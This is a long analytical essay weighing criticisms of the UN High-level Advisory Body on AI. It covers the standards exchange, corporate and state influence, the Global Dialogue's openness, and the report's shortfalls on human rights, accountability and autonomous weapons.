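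ICC supported non-binding outcomes for the Global Dialogue so that participants could compare practices without negotiating over wording. It also opposed separate tracks for governments and everyone else. Business groups' requests have barely changed since. In its comments before the first Dialogue, CCIA (2026) again asked for voluntary, industry-led standards and for a Dialogue that would "complement, not duplicate" other efforts. USCIB (2026) wanted a forum where organisations could show how they build and use AI.

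### The standards exchange

Recommendation 3 is the closest to these companies' everyday work. A technical standard is a document that sets out requirements or guidance for a product, service or process. One of the best known in AI, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage the risks of the systems it builds or uses, and independent auditors can check whether it complies. Standards are voluntary, but they gain force when governments cite them in laws or require them in public contracts. For instance, a company that follows a standard the EU has recognised under its AI Act is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law.

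The Advisory Body counted 117 AI standards adopted by ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE by June 2024, up from 3 in 2018 and 58 in 2022, but complained that they did not form a system. It said that terms like "fairness", "safety" and "transparency" had no agreed definitions, few standards covered energy consumption, and the people who wrote standards did not routinely consider human rights. It also cited companies it had consulted, including small ones in developing countries, which said that inconsistent standards raised their costs.

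A register would help with some of this. An official buying software for a hospital could look up which standards apply to testing it, who wrote them, and whether they define "bias" the same way. Standards bodies could see where standards were missing. Business had little reason to object to that, and ICC complained of similar problems in *AI governance and standards* (2025): overlapping standards, inconsistent terminology, and organisations that start new projects when a small change to an existing standard would do.

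The exchange would also be responsible for "debating and evaluating the standards and the processes for creating them". ISO, IEC and IEEE each have their own procedures for reaching consensus, and their standards compete for the attention of regulators and buyers. A UN-backed group that evaluated those standards would in effect be reviewing all three bodies. A bad review could lead a government to cite a rival's standard, and criticism of a body's procedures could cast doubt on everything it had published. The reviewers would include companies and campaigners with their own preferences. ICC's paper warns of "policy-driven standard setting", in which participants use technical projects to promote their political or trade interests, though it doesn't mention the exchange.

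Kerry briefly raised this concern about the July draft, but the standards bodies do not seem to have raised it publicly. CTA and WITSA had even asked the UN for something similar to the exchange, an inquiry to evaluate existing progress and the standards proposed for the safe deployment of AI. Unlike an inquiry, though, the exchange might continue indefinitely.

The Advisory Body anticipated the objection, writing that it was "not proposing that the United Nations adds to this proliferation of standards". It suggested that ITU, ISO/IEC and IEEE jointly lead a first summit on AI standards, with the AI office helping to set up the exchange. These bodies would then have a good deal of control over their own review.

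The report's other assurance, in paragraph 123, is weaker. The report "does not presently propose" that the UN do more than serve as a forum for "discussing and agreeing on standards". Agreeing on standards is the work of standards bodies, so even this role goes beyond keeping a register. The word "presently" also leaves room for a larger role, and the next sentence suggests that safety standards could one day become the basis for "monitoring and verification by an eventual agency". A standards official who read the paragraph closely would have had reason to be wary.

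The standards bodies built the exchange themselves. In October 2024, ISO, IEC and ITU announced an international summit on AI standards, which ANSI's *Advancing AI Standards Collaboration* (2024) described as a direct response to the UN's call. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, the three also proposed a database to implement the Compact's provision on an exchange. They launched it in July 2025 with more than 700 standards and technical reports. IEEE contributed over 100 standards, and IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Commitment to Advancing AI Governance* (2025) credited the Advisory Body's report with creating "the impetus" for the project.

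ITU says its *AI Standards Exchange Database* now covers more than 870 items. That figure can't be compared with the Advisory Body's 117, because it includes technical reports, unfinished standards and the work of more organisations. ITU describes the database as a searchable catalogue that sorts standards by industry and by the human activity that AI would automate. It provides the register, which was the uncontroversial part of recommendation 3, but buyers can't use it to tell which of two competing standards is better.

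The standards bodies took up some of the Advisory Body's criticism, though they will judge their own progress in addressing it. ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025) reports that ISO, IEC and ITU, at their summit in Seoul in December 2025, promised to consider social as well as technical questions when writing standards and to deepen their understanding of how standards affect human rights.

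### Company members and the complaint of industry influence

Some civil society groups had the opposite worry, that companies already had too much say at the UN. Annex A of the final report lists the Advisory Body's members without their employers, so it doesn't show how many came from companies. At least five of the 39 came from companies that develop AI. They included Manyika of Google, Murati of OpenAI, Kitano of Sony and Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, whom Gulf Business' *United Nations creates advisory body to address AI governance* (2023) lists among the executives. ETCentric's *Google, Microsoft, Sony Tapped for UN AI Governance Board* adds Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

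Five of 39 members is far from a majority, though one of the five was a co-chair. The terms of reference in Annex B are a bigger weakness, because they contain no provision on conflicts of interest. Serving in a personal capacity doesn't remove Manyika's interest in Google's success. Under the terms, the body must also respect "industry prerogatives" and rely on donors for its funding. Before Guterres chose the members, civil society organisations complained in Global Partners Digital's *Letter re High Level Advisory Board on AI* (2023) that his envoy's office had given too little information about the selection criteria and process.

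None of this shows that companies shaped the recommendations. The Advisory Body wrote that AI "cannot be left to the whims of markets alone" and that the concentration of decisions in the technology sector "cannot be justified". It also suggested a workshop on using competition law against concentrations of power among technology companies. The lack of binding obligations suits AI developers, but powerful governments also wanted a light arrangement. The outcome would probably have been much the same if no executives had taken part.

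The complaint became sharper when governments designed the Scientific Panel. The dispute was over seats, and nobody in this exchange opposed the draft requirement that candidates disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated. ICC welcomed the requirement, and CCIA left it unchanged in its edits. In their *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and its co-signatories also asked for safeguards against both "corporate capture" and "state dominance", and for members to keep disclosing their interests throughout their terms.

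The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, asked for industry-backed actors to be excluded altogether, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which experts with no direct ties to industry or government would write the assessments and companies would have an advisory role. That would give the Panel access to industry's knowledge without letting companies' employees decide the conclusions. It would also shrink the pool of experts, because many leading AI researchers work for companies.

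Governments did not adopt such a strict separation. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who heads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Their presence makes the Panel's procedures important, though it does not prove bias. Those procedures were slow to develop. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the founding resolution did not specify how the Panel would settle its rules of procedure. In the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. After the Panel published its first findings, Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* argued that neither the findings nor the Panel's organisational documents had explained how it would stay independent of industry or states.

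Executives have since become more prominent elsewhere in the UN system. In July 2026, ITU convened a separate AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by Marc Benioff of Salesforce and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, according to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026). In response, civil society groups argued in ECNL's *Open letter ITU AI Commission* (2026) that multistakeholder governance means more than distributing "seats around a table" and requires meaningful and accountable participation by everyone concerned.

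## The charge that it gave too much power to states and the UN Secretariat

Some civil society groups worried about companies' influence over the new UN bodies, but other critics thought governments and UN officials would gain the most. These critics often combined two separate claims. The first was that governments would crowd out companies, engineers and campaigners. The second was that UN headquarters in New York would crowd out both Geneva, home to ITU and the UN's human rights office, and specialised agencies elsewhere, such as UNESCO.

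Either claim could be true without the other. A Secretariat office in New York could consult campaigners every week, and an agency in Geneva can leave its big decisions to governments, as ITU does. The claims can also conflict, because a Secretary-General who can act independently takes some decisions away from governments.

### Alexander's "power grab"

Fiona Alexander made both claims in a July 2024 commentary for CEPA, which called the July draft's proposals a "backroom UN power grab". She first criticized the procedure. The Advisory Body had published interim recommendations two months after Guterres set it up, and she called its consultations in early 2024 "seemingly perfunctory". She wrote that the speed left observers wondering whether the experts were a "fig leaf" for the ambitions of UN staff in New York. She also objected that Guterres was due to present plans for carrying out the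 Global Digital Compact when the General Assembly opened on 10 September, 12 days before the summit that was due to adopt it.

The interim report, at least, was rushed, and Guterres set the deadline. But it didn't choose any institutions, and the members spent another nine months on the final report, which did. Her complaint that the core proposals appeared early in the Compact is weak evidence of a plot, but it points to a problem she didn't spell out. The Compact talks were already under way, so anyone the Advisory Body consulted in May was commenting on ideas that governments had begun to settle elsewhere.

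Alexander then argued that the UN's specialised agencies are "more open and participatory" than the Secretary-General's headquarters, and that digital policy should stay in the multistakeholder forums that had handled it for two decades. She feared that moving it out of them would benefit authoritarian governments, which she wrote had long wanted the UN to impose a censored internet. She cited a meeting in Dubai about a decade earlier, where Russia, China and several Arab governments pushed for more control and the US, Europe and Japan held them off.

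The Dubai meeting is an odd example for her to use, because it was a meeting of the ITU, one of the agencies she would rather trust with AI. UN headquarters had little to do with the attempt she fears. On her account, Dubai was dangerous because governments were deciding rules for the internet. If that is the worry, whether a body can adopt rules by agreement among states matters much more than which city it is based in, and none of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations would set up a negotiation of that kind.

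Lynch cited others who shared the fear. An informal paper by a coalition of civil society groups warned that authoritarian efforts against the multistakeholder internet were "finding new life" through the Compact. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, pointed out to Lynch that the April draft of the Compact called for a "free, universal and secure" internet, a phrase China often uses, instead of the usual UN wording, "open, global and interoperable". These worries are reasonable, but they don't count against the Advisory Body because they concern the wording of the Compact, which diplomats wrote.

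### The silence procedure

The use of the silence procedure in negotiating the Global Digital Compact did the most to make the process look closed. Under this procedure, a single government could reopen the text by objecting before the deadline. The General Assembly first used the procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024).

On Friday 12 July 2024, Sweden and Zambia, which were leading the Compact talks, sent the third revision to all UN member states and gave them until 3 p.m. the following Tuesday to object. Alexander described this silence procedure as a way to pressure everyone into accepting flawed texts, and reported that the US, Europe, Canada, New Zealand, Australia and Japan had objected, partly because of the AI proposals.

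Alexander's list of objectors is incomplete, which makes the dispute look like democracies resisting a power grab by the UN in New York. Less than an hour after the deadline, Chris Disspain, who works for a domain-name company, posted a longer one to a mailing list, in a thread cited here as Yamasaki and Disspain's *Blog on the GDC and Internet governance* (2024). Besides the Western governments, he named Russia, India and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries. By his list, nearly every major group of countries disliked something in the text. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a scholar of internet policy, also named Russia and the Group of 77 in DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024).

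What they disliked is harder to establish. Kleinwächter reported that Western governments objected to the chapters on data, AI and follow-up, which proposed new institutions, and thought the text did too little for the Internet Governance Forum. On another mailing list thread, Veni Markovski and Mallory Knodel discussed some of the paragraphs that governments had reopened. One affirmed the "full involvement" of companies, civil society and technical experts in internet governance, and another committed states to refrain from internet shutdowns. Markovski, who works for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, didn't yet know what the objections were. A government might reopen a paragraph on shutdowns to weaken or strengthen it. Still, the reopening of these paragraphs is the part of the record that gives Alexander's fear some support.

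Russia's later conduct gives the charge less support. On the day the Pact for the Future was adopted, with the Compact as an annex, Russia submitted a last-minute amendment whose sponsors included Belarus and North Korea. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation called this an attempt to derail the whole agreement. Russia would have had little reason to submit the amendment if it expected the new UN mechanisms to serve its interests, although it might have had other grievances against the Pact.

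The silence procedure was also not very effective at keeping governments from objecting, but it did shut out people outside government, who had no right to object. In ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), organisations that had followed the talks from the start complained on 19 July that the third revision, unlike all the earlier ones, had not been published. Markovski expected the next round to involve only member states, and Kleinwächter reported that the organisers planned no more consultations with anyone else.

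So the episode is decent evidence that governments crowded others out of the Compact, but weak evidence about the Secretariat's power. Although Gill's office was promoting the Compact, two member states ran the talks and other member states stopped them.

### Whether one office means fewer ways in

In its analysis of the final report, Global Partners Digital granted that every existing UN agency and forum has trouble including outsiders, but argued that groups unable to get a hearing in one can try another. The report would put most of its new bodies and processes under a single office, which the organisation expected to be in New York. If that office turned out to be closed or opaque, a group it ignored would have nowhere else to take its case on those matters.

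Komaitis had made a similar criticism in April, when he told Lynch that he saw "an attempt at concentration" of governance functions inside the Secretary-General's office and that experience with the internet favoured decentralised arrangements. He was talking about the draft Compact, which called for a UN office on digital technology. He welcomed the draft's frequent references to human rights, which he called "a big deal".

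Global Partners Digital presented the single office as a departure from the *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society*, which governments agreed in 2005 at the end of the World Summit on the Information Society. The Agenda defines internet governance as the shared work of governments, the private sector and civil society "in their respective roles", and calls for a multistakeholder approach "as far as possible, at all levels". It also led to the Internet Governance Forum, which has no oversight powers and makes no binding decisions.

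But the Tunis Agenda was a compromise, and governments can quote it too. It calls authority over public policy on the internet "the sovereign right of States". Governments were to exercise it on an equal footing with each other, while staying out of "day-to-day technical and operational matters". This division suited the internet because companies and technical bodies already ran the network and governments mostly wanted a say over policy. It fits AI poorly, because questions such as whether developers must test their models, or who should pay for computing power in poor countries, are matters of public policy from the start, and the Tunis Agenda left those to states.

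The Agenda also counts against the view that the Secretary-General's involvement makes a process closed. In Tunis, governments asked the Secretary-General to convene the Internet Governance Forum, which campaigners hold up as the model of openness, and to invite all stakeholders to it.

That leaves the practical argument about having several ways in, which I take to be the better one in any case.

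The charge has a limit, though, because a new office doesn't close existing forums unless it absorbs their work, and the Advisory Body wanted people to keep using ITU's AI for Good meeting, the Internet Governance Forum and UNESCO's forum on AI ethics. The risk is that governments would shift their attention to the new bodies, leaving the old ones with less to decide. The Internet Society worried instead that each new multilateral process gives small organisations and small governments one more to follow.

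### What the final report gave to whom

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a policy dialogue that was both "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder". Governments would lead one part of each session, and companies and civil society would contribute to the other. Companies and civil society would serve only as advisers, since the stated purpose was for member states to share good practice, "drawing on the expertise of stakeholders". This lesser role matters little in a forum that makes no decisions, but the body also wrote that member states would decide whether to start a formal process towards a stronger agency.

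Two other recommendations count against the claim that governments would crowd out everyone else. Recommendation 3 would give seats on the standards exchange to standards bodies, companies, civil society and the scientific panel, and doesn't mention governments as such. Under recommendation 5, the board of the global fund would include people from government, business, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies.

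The claim about the Secretariat in New York is harder to dismiss. The AI office could not make rules, but its suggested tasks included helping to recruit the scientific panel, servicing the dialogue, working out how to govern the fund and publishing a yearly list of investment priorities. Officials who draft shortlists and agendas have influence even if they make no formal decisions. The members also wanted the office to help the UN system "speak with one voice" on AI, and an agency with its own views might not welcome that.

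The plan for the office included some checks. The office would report to member states every quarter, borrow staff from UN agencies and co-lead a steering committee with ITU, UNESCO and the UN's trade and development body. Under this plan, the Secretariat would have gained a good deal of influence over agendas but very little authority.

### What governments kept for themselves

Governments spent the first eight months of 2025 turning two of the recommendations into institutions. According to the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the consultations began with a meeting for member states in January, followed by one for other stakeholders on 18 February and a second for member states on 19 February. Member states then negotiated the text, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 26 August as *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment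 and functioning* (2025).

| Question | Final report, 2024 | General Assembly's rules, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the Scientific Panel? | States and individuals nominate 30 to 50 members, much as for the Advisory Body | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call; the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who decides whether it continues? | The Secretary-General reviews it after three to five years | The General Assembly, at its review of the Compact |
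| Who provides the staff? | The AI office, with agencies such as ITU and UNESCO | The whole UN system, including the inter-agency working group, within existing resources |
| Where does the dialogue meet? | New York, Geneva and cities in the Global South | Geneva and New York in turn |
| Who sets its topics? | Left open, with the AI office servicing it | Two co-chairs whom the President of the General Assembly appoints |

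The Secretary-General got less control over the Panel's membership, future and staff than the Advisory Body had proposed, so Alexander's prediction about New York has mostly failed. Most of that control went instead to the General Assembly, where only governments vote. For anyone who feared both governments and the Secretariat, this eased the concern about the Secretariat but added to the one about governments.

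The Global Dialogue is open to "all relevant stakeholders". The resolution provides for a multistakeholder plenary, thematic discussions and a high-level segment for governments. It encourages donors to pay for people from developing countries to attend but doesn't set money aside for this.

Groups outside government have much less of a role in the Dialogue's conclusions. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must take these groups' contributions into account when they hold intergovernmental talks on priorities, but only governments will be party to the resulting "common understandings". According to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), an earlier draft would have gone further by starting consultations on a separate resolution on AI governance. The version governments adopted is weaker, but it still invites everyone to the discussion and leaves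 governments alone to agree on its conclusions.

### Who got a hearing in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations counted more than 3,000 participants, including people from over 1,000 organisations outside government. In a United Nations proposal for its structure, the organisers had promised a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" meeting, and some of the arrangements fit that description. CADE's *UN begins organising thematic leadership for AI governance summit* reported that they planned for each thematic session to have one co-chair from a government and one from another group, such as academia or civil society.

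Preparation for the Dialogue was also fairly open. Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research organisation Digital Futures Lab, report that the co-chairs held online, in-person and written consultations, and that civil society sent more written submissions than any other group. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. The organisers asked contributors how the Dialogue should work and what it could add to existing initiatives.

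According to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, people from outside government had to be accredited and registered to attend in person, and nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity. This excluded independent researchers and affected workers with no organisation to represent, although anyone could watch the UN's webcast.

In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions praised the Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, for their "careful stewardship". But they found that chances for governments and other participants to engage with each other directly "remained limited", and that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little representation. The complaint about engagement is serious because the Dialogue produces no binding decisions, so outsiders who can't talk to governments there get little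 from attending.

The coalitions' requests for the second Dialogue suggest what went wrong at the first. They want the organisers to confirm speakers once they are on the list and to announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead. They also want plenary speaking roles for civil society organisations when the organisers allot places to developing countries, and a way for people who attend but can't take the floor to contribute. The coalitions don't say how many people missed a speaking slot, so it is hard to tell deliberate exclusion from the poor organisation of a first meeting. Late panel changes look more like poor organisation, while a format in which governments and campaigners mostly speak one after another looks more like a deliberate choice.

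Aneja and Gupta think the deeper problem is that senior state officials largely set the terms of the process, while civil society still only contributes evidence to it. They propose formal ways for evidence from affected communities to shape the Dialogue's priorities and findings. They also noticed that the discussions largely left out domestic surveillance. That omission would suit an authoritarian government, as Alexander might have predicted, but many democracies would also prefer to avoid the subject.

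The decentralised system that Global Partners Digital wanted to protect has survived. In its 2026 guide, *UN AI Governance*, the organisation advises campaigners to follow announcements from ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office in New York, since preparations involve all three. This takes more work than following one office, but it also gives campaigners several places to ask for a hearing.

The day after the Dialogue closed, 180 officials, campaigners, company representatives and academics met for a full day at the UN's Geneva headquarters, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). The conveners included civil society groups, universities and the UN Human Rights Office. The meeting supports the argument that outsiders benefit from having many UN bodies close together. It is also some evidence against the view that the Secretariat is closed to outsiders,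 because the Human Rights Office is part of the Secretariat.

Participants may find it harder to get into New York when the Dialogue moves there in May 2027. The five coalitions have asked the organisers to help participants obtain visas, especially people from the Global South. The US government, which did not attend the first meeting, will have to issue those visas.

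## The charge that it gave up on common norms and human rights

A hearing at the UN is more useful when governments have agreed on norms that outsiders can hold them to. A norm is a shared rule or standard of conduct, whether or not a treaty makes it binding. In 2023 the Advisory Body set out to bring countries' AI rules into line with common norms, above all human rights law. Global Partners Digital thought that by September 2024 the body had settled for getting countries to cooperate. Comparing the 2023 and 2024 reports is a good way to check this, because the members listed in the first what they thought international governance had to do.

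### From seven functions to seven recommendations

In its interim report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI used a method it called "form follows function", in which members would decide what tasks international governance had to perform before designing institutions for them. They looked for gaps in nine existing initiatives, including the EU's AI Act and China's interim rules for AI services, and arrived at seven functions. They ranked these by "hardness", from studying the technology, which imposes no obligations, up to enforcing rules.

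| Function in the interim report | Closest recommendation in the final report | What no recommendation covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess where AI is heading | Scientific panel | Rating individual models by risk |
| 2. Make national rules compatible and ground them in international norms | Policy dialogue | A global governance framework endorsed at the UN |
| 3. Develop and harmonise standards, safety and risk management frameworks | Standards exchange | Developing common standards, except for training data |
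| 4. Help people develop and use AI across borders | Capacity network; data framework | Legal liability and dispute resolution |
| 5. Share talent, computing power and data | Capacity network; global fund; data framework | Very little |
| 6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergencies | Panel's extra reports; voluntary sharing of incidents in the dialogue | Emergency response |
| 7. Hold states and companies to norms, some of them perhaps binding | Data framework, for training data only | Binding norms, verification and enforcement |

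Most of the harder functions fared worse, but function 5, on sharing resources, got three recommendations. The Advisory Body explained in the final report that, according to the feedback it received, states would need treaty obligations before anyone built institutions to monitor and enforce them. It therefore put "norm elaboration", the work of negotiating new norms, on a list of harder functions that AI might one day require. Some of those it consulted did not want to wait and asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth".

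The interim timetable partly supports the decision to wait. The members had estimated that scientific assessment would take 6 to 12 months to set up, negotiating norms 24 to 36 months, and enforcement and verification 36 months. Starting with the quicker tasks doesn't necessarily mean abandoning the slower ones. But the members had also estimated that aligning existing norms and harmonising policies would take 12 to 24 months, the same as capacity building. The final report proposed a network and a fund for capacity building, but only a twice-yearly discussion for aligning norms.

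Pressure from governments may partly explain this. In its feedback on the interim report, which Digital Watch published alongside the Advisory Body's text, the US government praised the members for building on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But it also opposed new UN mechanisms and asked the members to reconsider whether the UN had any role in setting standards beyond ITU's. Of the five guiding principles, the one on human rights and international law won the strongest support in the consultations, but this is less impressive because a government can easily support human rights as the foundation of AI governance while opposing new mechanisms for applying them.

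### Why Global Partners Digital called it a plug-in

Global Partners Digital argued that the Advisory Body had shifted from asking which functions governance needs to asking what was missing from the existing patchwork. It called the result piecemeal and thought a collection of gap-fillers would neither deliver the accountability that the interim report had promised nor strengthen existing initiatives. Because governments already had plenty of AI forums, it thought the new ones might attract too little support to matter. It saw the UN's real strength as harmonising norms on the basis of human rights law, using the UN bodies that already interpret that law.

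It also argued that the UN should be able to monitor risks and harmonise standards before helping to spread access to AI. The Advisory Body instead proposed to do all this at once, and wanted the global fund to pay for its first projects within six months.

The organisation described the change accurately. In the interim report, the members imagined a body that "harmonises policies", builds common understandings and collects good practice. The final report dropped the harmonising but kept the other two functions, and it called global governance of all aspects of AI "impossible and undesirable". The members restated their functions-first method only in a box of lessons for a possible future agency, and they arranged the recommendations around gaps. Kerry had noticed the same departure in the July draft, though he wanted the UN to do less.

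But Global Partners Digital judged the interim report too favourably in hindsight. In April 2024, it had co-published a study in which Canales and colleagues wrote that the section on function 2 "leaves much to be desired" about how aligning norms would work in practice. They also advised the Advisory Body to focus on research, risk monitoring and coordination, and to build more consensus before taking up the other functions. Postponing enforcement was close to what they had recommended. The fair complaint is the narrower one that the Advisory Body provided only a forum for discussion to support coordination, which was one of their priorities.

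The first Global Dialogue was well attended, and Global Partners Digital itself now advises campaigners on taking part, which suggests it doesn't consider the meeting irrelevant. But attendance doesn't show that the Dialogue will change anyone's rules. The first real test will be whether governments can agree on the "common understandings" due from the second Dialogue in 2027, and what those understandings contain.

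### What seventeen institutions could teach the UN

In the interim report, the members had named several existing institutions, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as sources of inspiration without asking how well they served human rights. In the April study, Canales and colleagues took up that question by examining 17 institutions and processes that the Advisory Body or academic authors had suggested as models. For each, they asked what effect its work had on people's rights and whether its structure let affected people take part. They relied mostly on public documents, with a few interviews, and described their findings as preliminary. One of the 17, a UN advisory service on digital human rights, existed only as a proposal.

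The study's findings were mostly about who has a say in decisions. CERN, the European physics laboratory, publishes its research openly and keeps governments and companies at a distance, but civil society appears to have no way to influence its decisions. Gavi, which funds vaccines in poor countries, gives civil society a permanent board seat but the people who receive the vaccines no direct voice. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change adopts its reports by consensus, which lets states press for the removal of inconvenient evidence. The study therefore recommended that an AI panel report disagreement openly, which is broadly compatible with the Advisory Body's proposal for the Scientific Panel.

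The sharpest findings concerned the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body that Klein and Patrick had offered as a model for small groups of democracies. The study found that the task force had harmed human rights, with developing countries and vulnerable groups suffering most, because it was too punitive and inflexible. Five months later, the Advisory Body praised the task force's peer reviews as "flexible" and called the organisation a useful template for AI. Its members may have had good reasons to disagree with the study, but their final report doesn't mention the harm, even though the authors had asked them to consider this kind of question.

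The authors also wanted to make access to AI conditional on accepting norms. They pointed to the IAEA, which requires countries that want technical help with nuclear energy to accept its standards. The Advisory Body described this bargain approvingly but didn't build it into the global fund. It suggested only that the fund could pay for safety testing tools and encourage countries to develop common templates.

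I think the Advisory Body was right about this. The conditions would apply only to countries that need help getting computing power, not to the countries and companies that already have it. A condition on aid to Malawi is a poor way to hold powerful developers to human rights law. The case for building human rights checks into the projects themselves is stronger, since a government could use donated computing power for surveillance.

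Finally, the study called on the UN to carry out a human rights impact assessment before creating any new body, and to publish the results. Such an assessment identifies in advance whose rights a project might affect and how to prevent harm. None of the seven recommendations includes one. The omission seems minor for a panel that writes reports or a forum that makes no decisions, but it would matter much more for the fund, the data framework, or any future agency modeled on the Financial Action Task Force.

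### Who answers for harm

Several other critics wanted the Advisory Body to say more about responsibility, but they were responding to the interim report, so whether their objections still apply depends on the final text.

The most detailed criticism came from David Kaye, a law professor and former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression. In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, Kaye (2024) welcomed the interim report's commitment to international law but found it vague. He called it "glaring" that the members never mentioned the UN human rights office, which had already done significant work on AI. He also criticized the absence of the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out what states must do about harm by companies and what companies should do themselves.

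The Advisory Body fixed both omissions in its final report. It cited the Guiding Principles as useful experience for holding companies to account, suggested that the human rights office lend staff to the AI office, and gave the human rights office the subject of human rights accountability in the policy dialogue. This still fell some way short of the central role Kaye wanted. The Advisory Body did not name the human rights office among the agencies that would help lead the AI office's steering committee, so the human rights office could join only as one of the "other relevant" entities.

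Kaye also asked what should happen when protecting people's data conflicts with using it to build AI, and said the final report would have to take a position. The Advisory Body declined to, writing that its data framework would not create new rights over data "nor prescribe how existing rights apply internationally". This may be the best single piece of evidence for the charge, because the members were proposing a new UN framework for data and still left each jurisdiction to resolve this specific conflict for itself.

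Joanna Bryson, who teaches AI governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, objected to how the members described AI. In *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor*, which she wrote with Barbora Bromová in response to the same consultation, she argued that AI is a set of techniques and services, so it makes no sense to ask what "it" will do. The people and companies that build, sell and use AI are responsible for the results. She disputed the claim that liability was unclear, since whoever sold a harmful product is responsible unless they can show that the customer misused it. She suggested that officials who treat AI as mysterious help the companies that would rather not be regulated.

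The final report is only slightly better in this respect. The members at least mentioned people when they warned that "ever-fewer individuals" might answer for harm from decisions they had automated. In a footnote, they suggested a debate on requiring every AI system to be transparent enough for investigators to trace its effects to someone legally responsible. But they still described AI's "autonomy" as a challenge for regulators, and none of their recommendations deals with liability.

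*Responsible AI Governance* came from more than 20 researchers. They drew on a survey with 13 replies and an online discussion with 20 people, so it represents informed opinion rather than a broad sample. It called for legally binding norms to supplement voluntary ones, and for less reliance on self-regulation. It treated human rights law as a shared way to assess harm and decide who is responsible. It also recommended that countries regulate AI wherever people use it, even if the company is registered elsewhere, which national governments could do without waiting for the UN.

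These critics agreed about accountability but not about common norms. Global Partners Digital wanted the UN to harmonise norms. Kaye asked why a country's rules on AI should have to fit with its neighbour's, and suspected that multinational companies would benefit most if they did. Bryson doubted that the UN should align norms. She thought UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics had already fulfilled function 2, and preferred to respect the differences between countries. Yet she called monitoring and verification "essential", while Global Partners Digital was willing to wait for more consensus on accountability.

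So the Advisory Body could not have satisfied all of them by doing more of one thing. Its failure on accountability is easier to establish than its failure on norms, because its members identified the problem themselves. They wrote that accountability and remedies for harm were often notable mainly "for their absence", but put remedies on the list of functions for later. Suppose a faulty facial recognition match leads to an innocent man's arrest. The Scientific Panel might report on the technology's error rate and participants in the dialogue might discuss it, but nothing in the seven recommendations would help him get compensation. Under several human rights treaties he could complain to a UN committee about his government, if it has accepted the procedure, but not about the company that sold the software.

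### Weapons as the test case

The gap between what the Advisory Body's members said and what they recommended is widest on military AI. Their strongest language on the subject is in Box 3 of the final report, where they called for red lines and for a treaty on autonomous weapons, an idea 120 countries supported. They also wrote there that "kill decisions should not be automated through AI". They wanted governments to make weapons manufacturers carry out legal and technical reviews, and to keep powerful systems away from criminal and terrorist groups. These demands are more specific than any they made of civilian developers in the report.

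None of them became a recommendation. Timcke connected the omission to the Advisory Body's wider reluctance to name things that nobody should build. He wanted it to be "more forthright" about which areas of AI development were ill-advised. The members did this in Box 3, but not in the recommendations.

The members' own evidence supports his view that leaving weapons out was a mistake. They held three expert consultations on peace and security, more than on any other subject. In their survey of 348 AI experts, 75 per cent were concerned or very concerned about states using AI in armed conflict. Only damage to the information people rely on concerned more of them. The members also listed AI in armed conflict among the topics that major international initiatives had neglected, which disadvantaged the regions that cared about those topics.

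The AI office's focus on civilian uses is also odd, because the members didn't believe that civilian and military AI could easily be separated. They wrote that the UN's aviation agency was an imperfect model because civilian uses of aircraft are easy to tell apart from military ones and "this is not the case with general-purpose AI". If so, an office that studies only the civilian uses of an AI model will miss part of its risk.

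The best defence of the omission is that governments were already negotiating elsewhere. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armed conflict and arms control, describes a UN expert group mandated from 2024 to 2026 to draft elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The General Assembly has also adopted two resolutions on military AI. States taking part in REAIM, a series of government-led summits on the subject, noted both resolutions at their 2026 meeting. Guterres had told the Advisory Body not to duplicate existing forums. A new UN body on weapons would have duplicated them, and recommending one might have turned military powers against all of the report's recommendations.

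This is a good reason not to propose a new weapons body, but a recommendation could have supported the existing talks, which needed help. The expert group works by consensus, so a minority can hold up the text, and its mandate leaves open whether the result will be legally binding. SIPRI counts ten days of meetings in 2025. The Advisory Body could, at no cost to the UN's budget, have made the call for a treaty its eighth recommendation, or it could have asked the Scientific Panel to also cover military uses.

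Enforcing the red lines would also be a problem. The Advisory Body wrote in a footnote that red lines would be enforceable only if countries everywhere accepted them and someone monitored compliance. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a later appeal about advanced AI more generally, likewise asks for "robust enforcement mechanisms". Yet monitoring compliance is one of the functions that the Advisory Body left for later, so even if states had adopted the red line in Box 3, nothing in the seven recommendations would have helped anyone detect violations.

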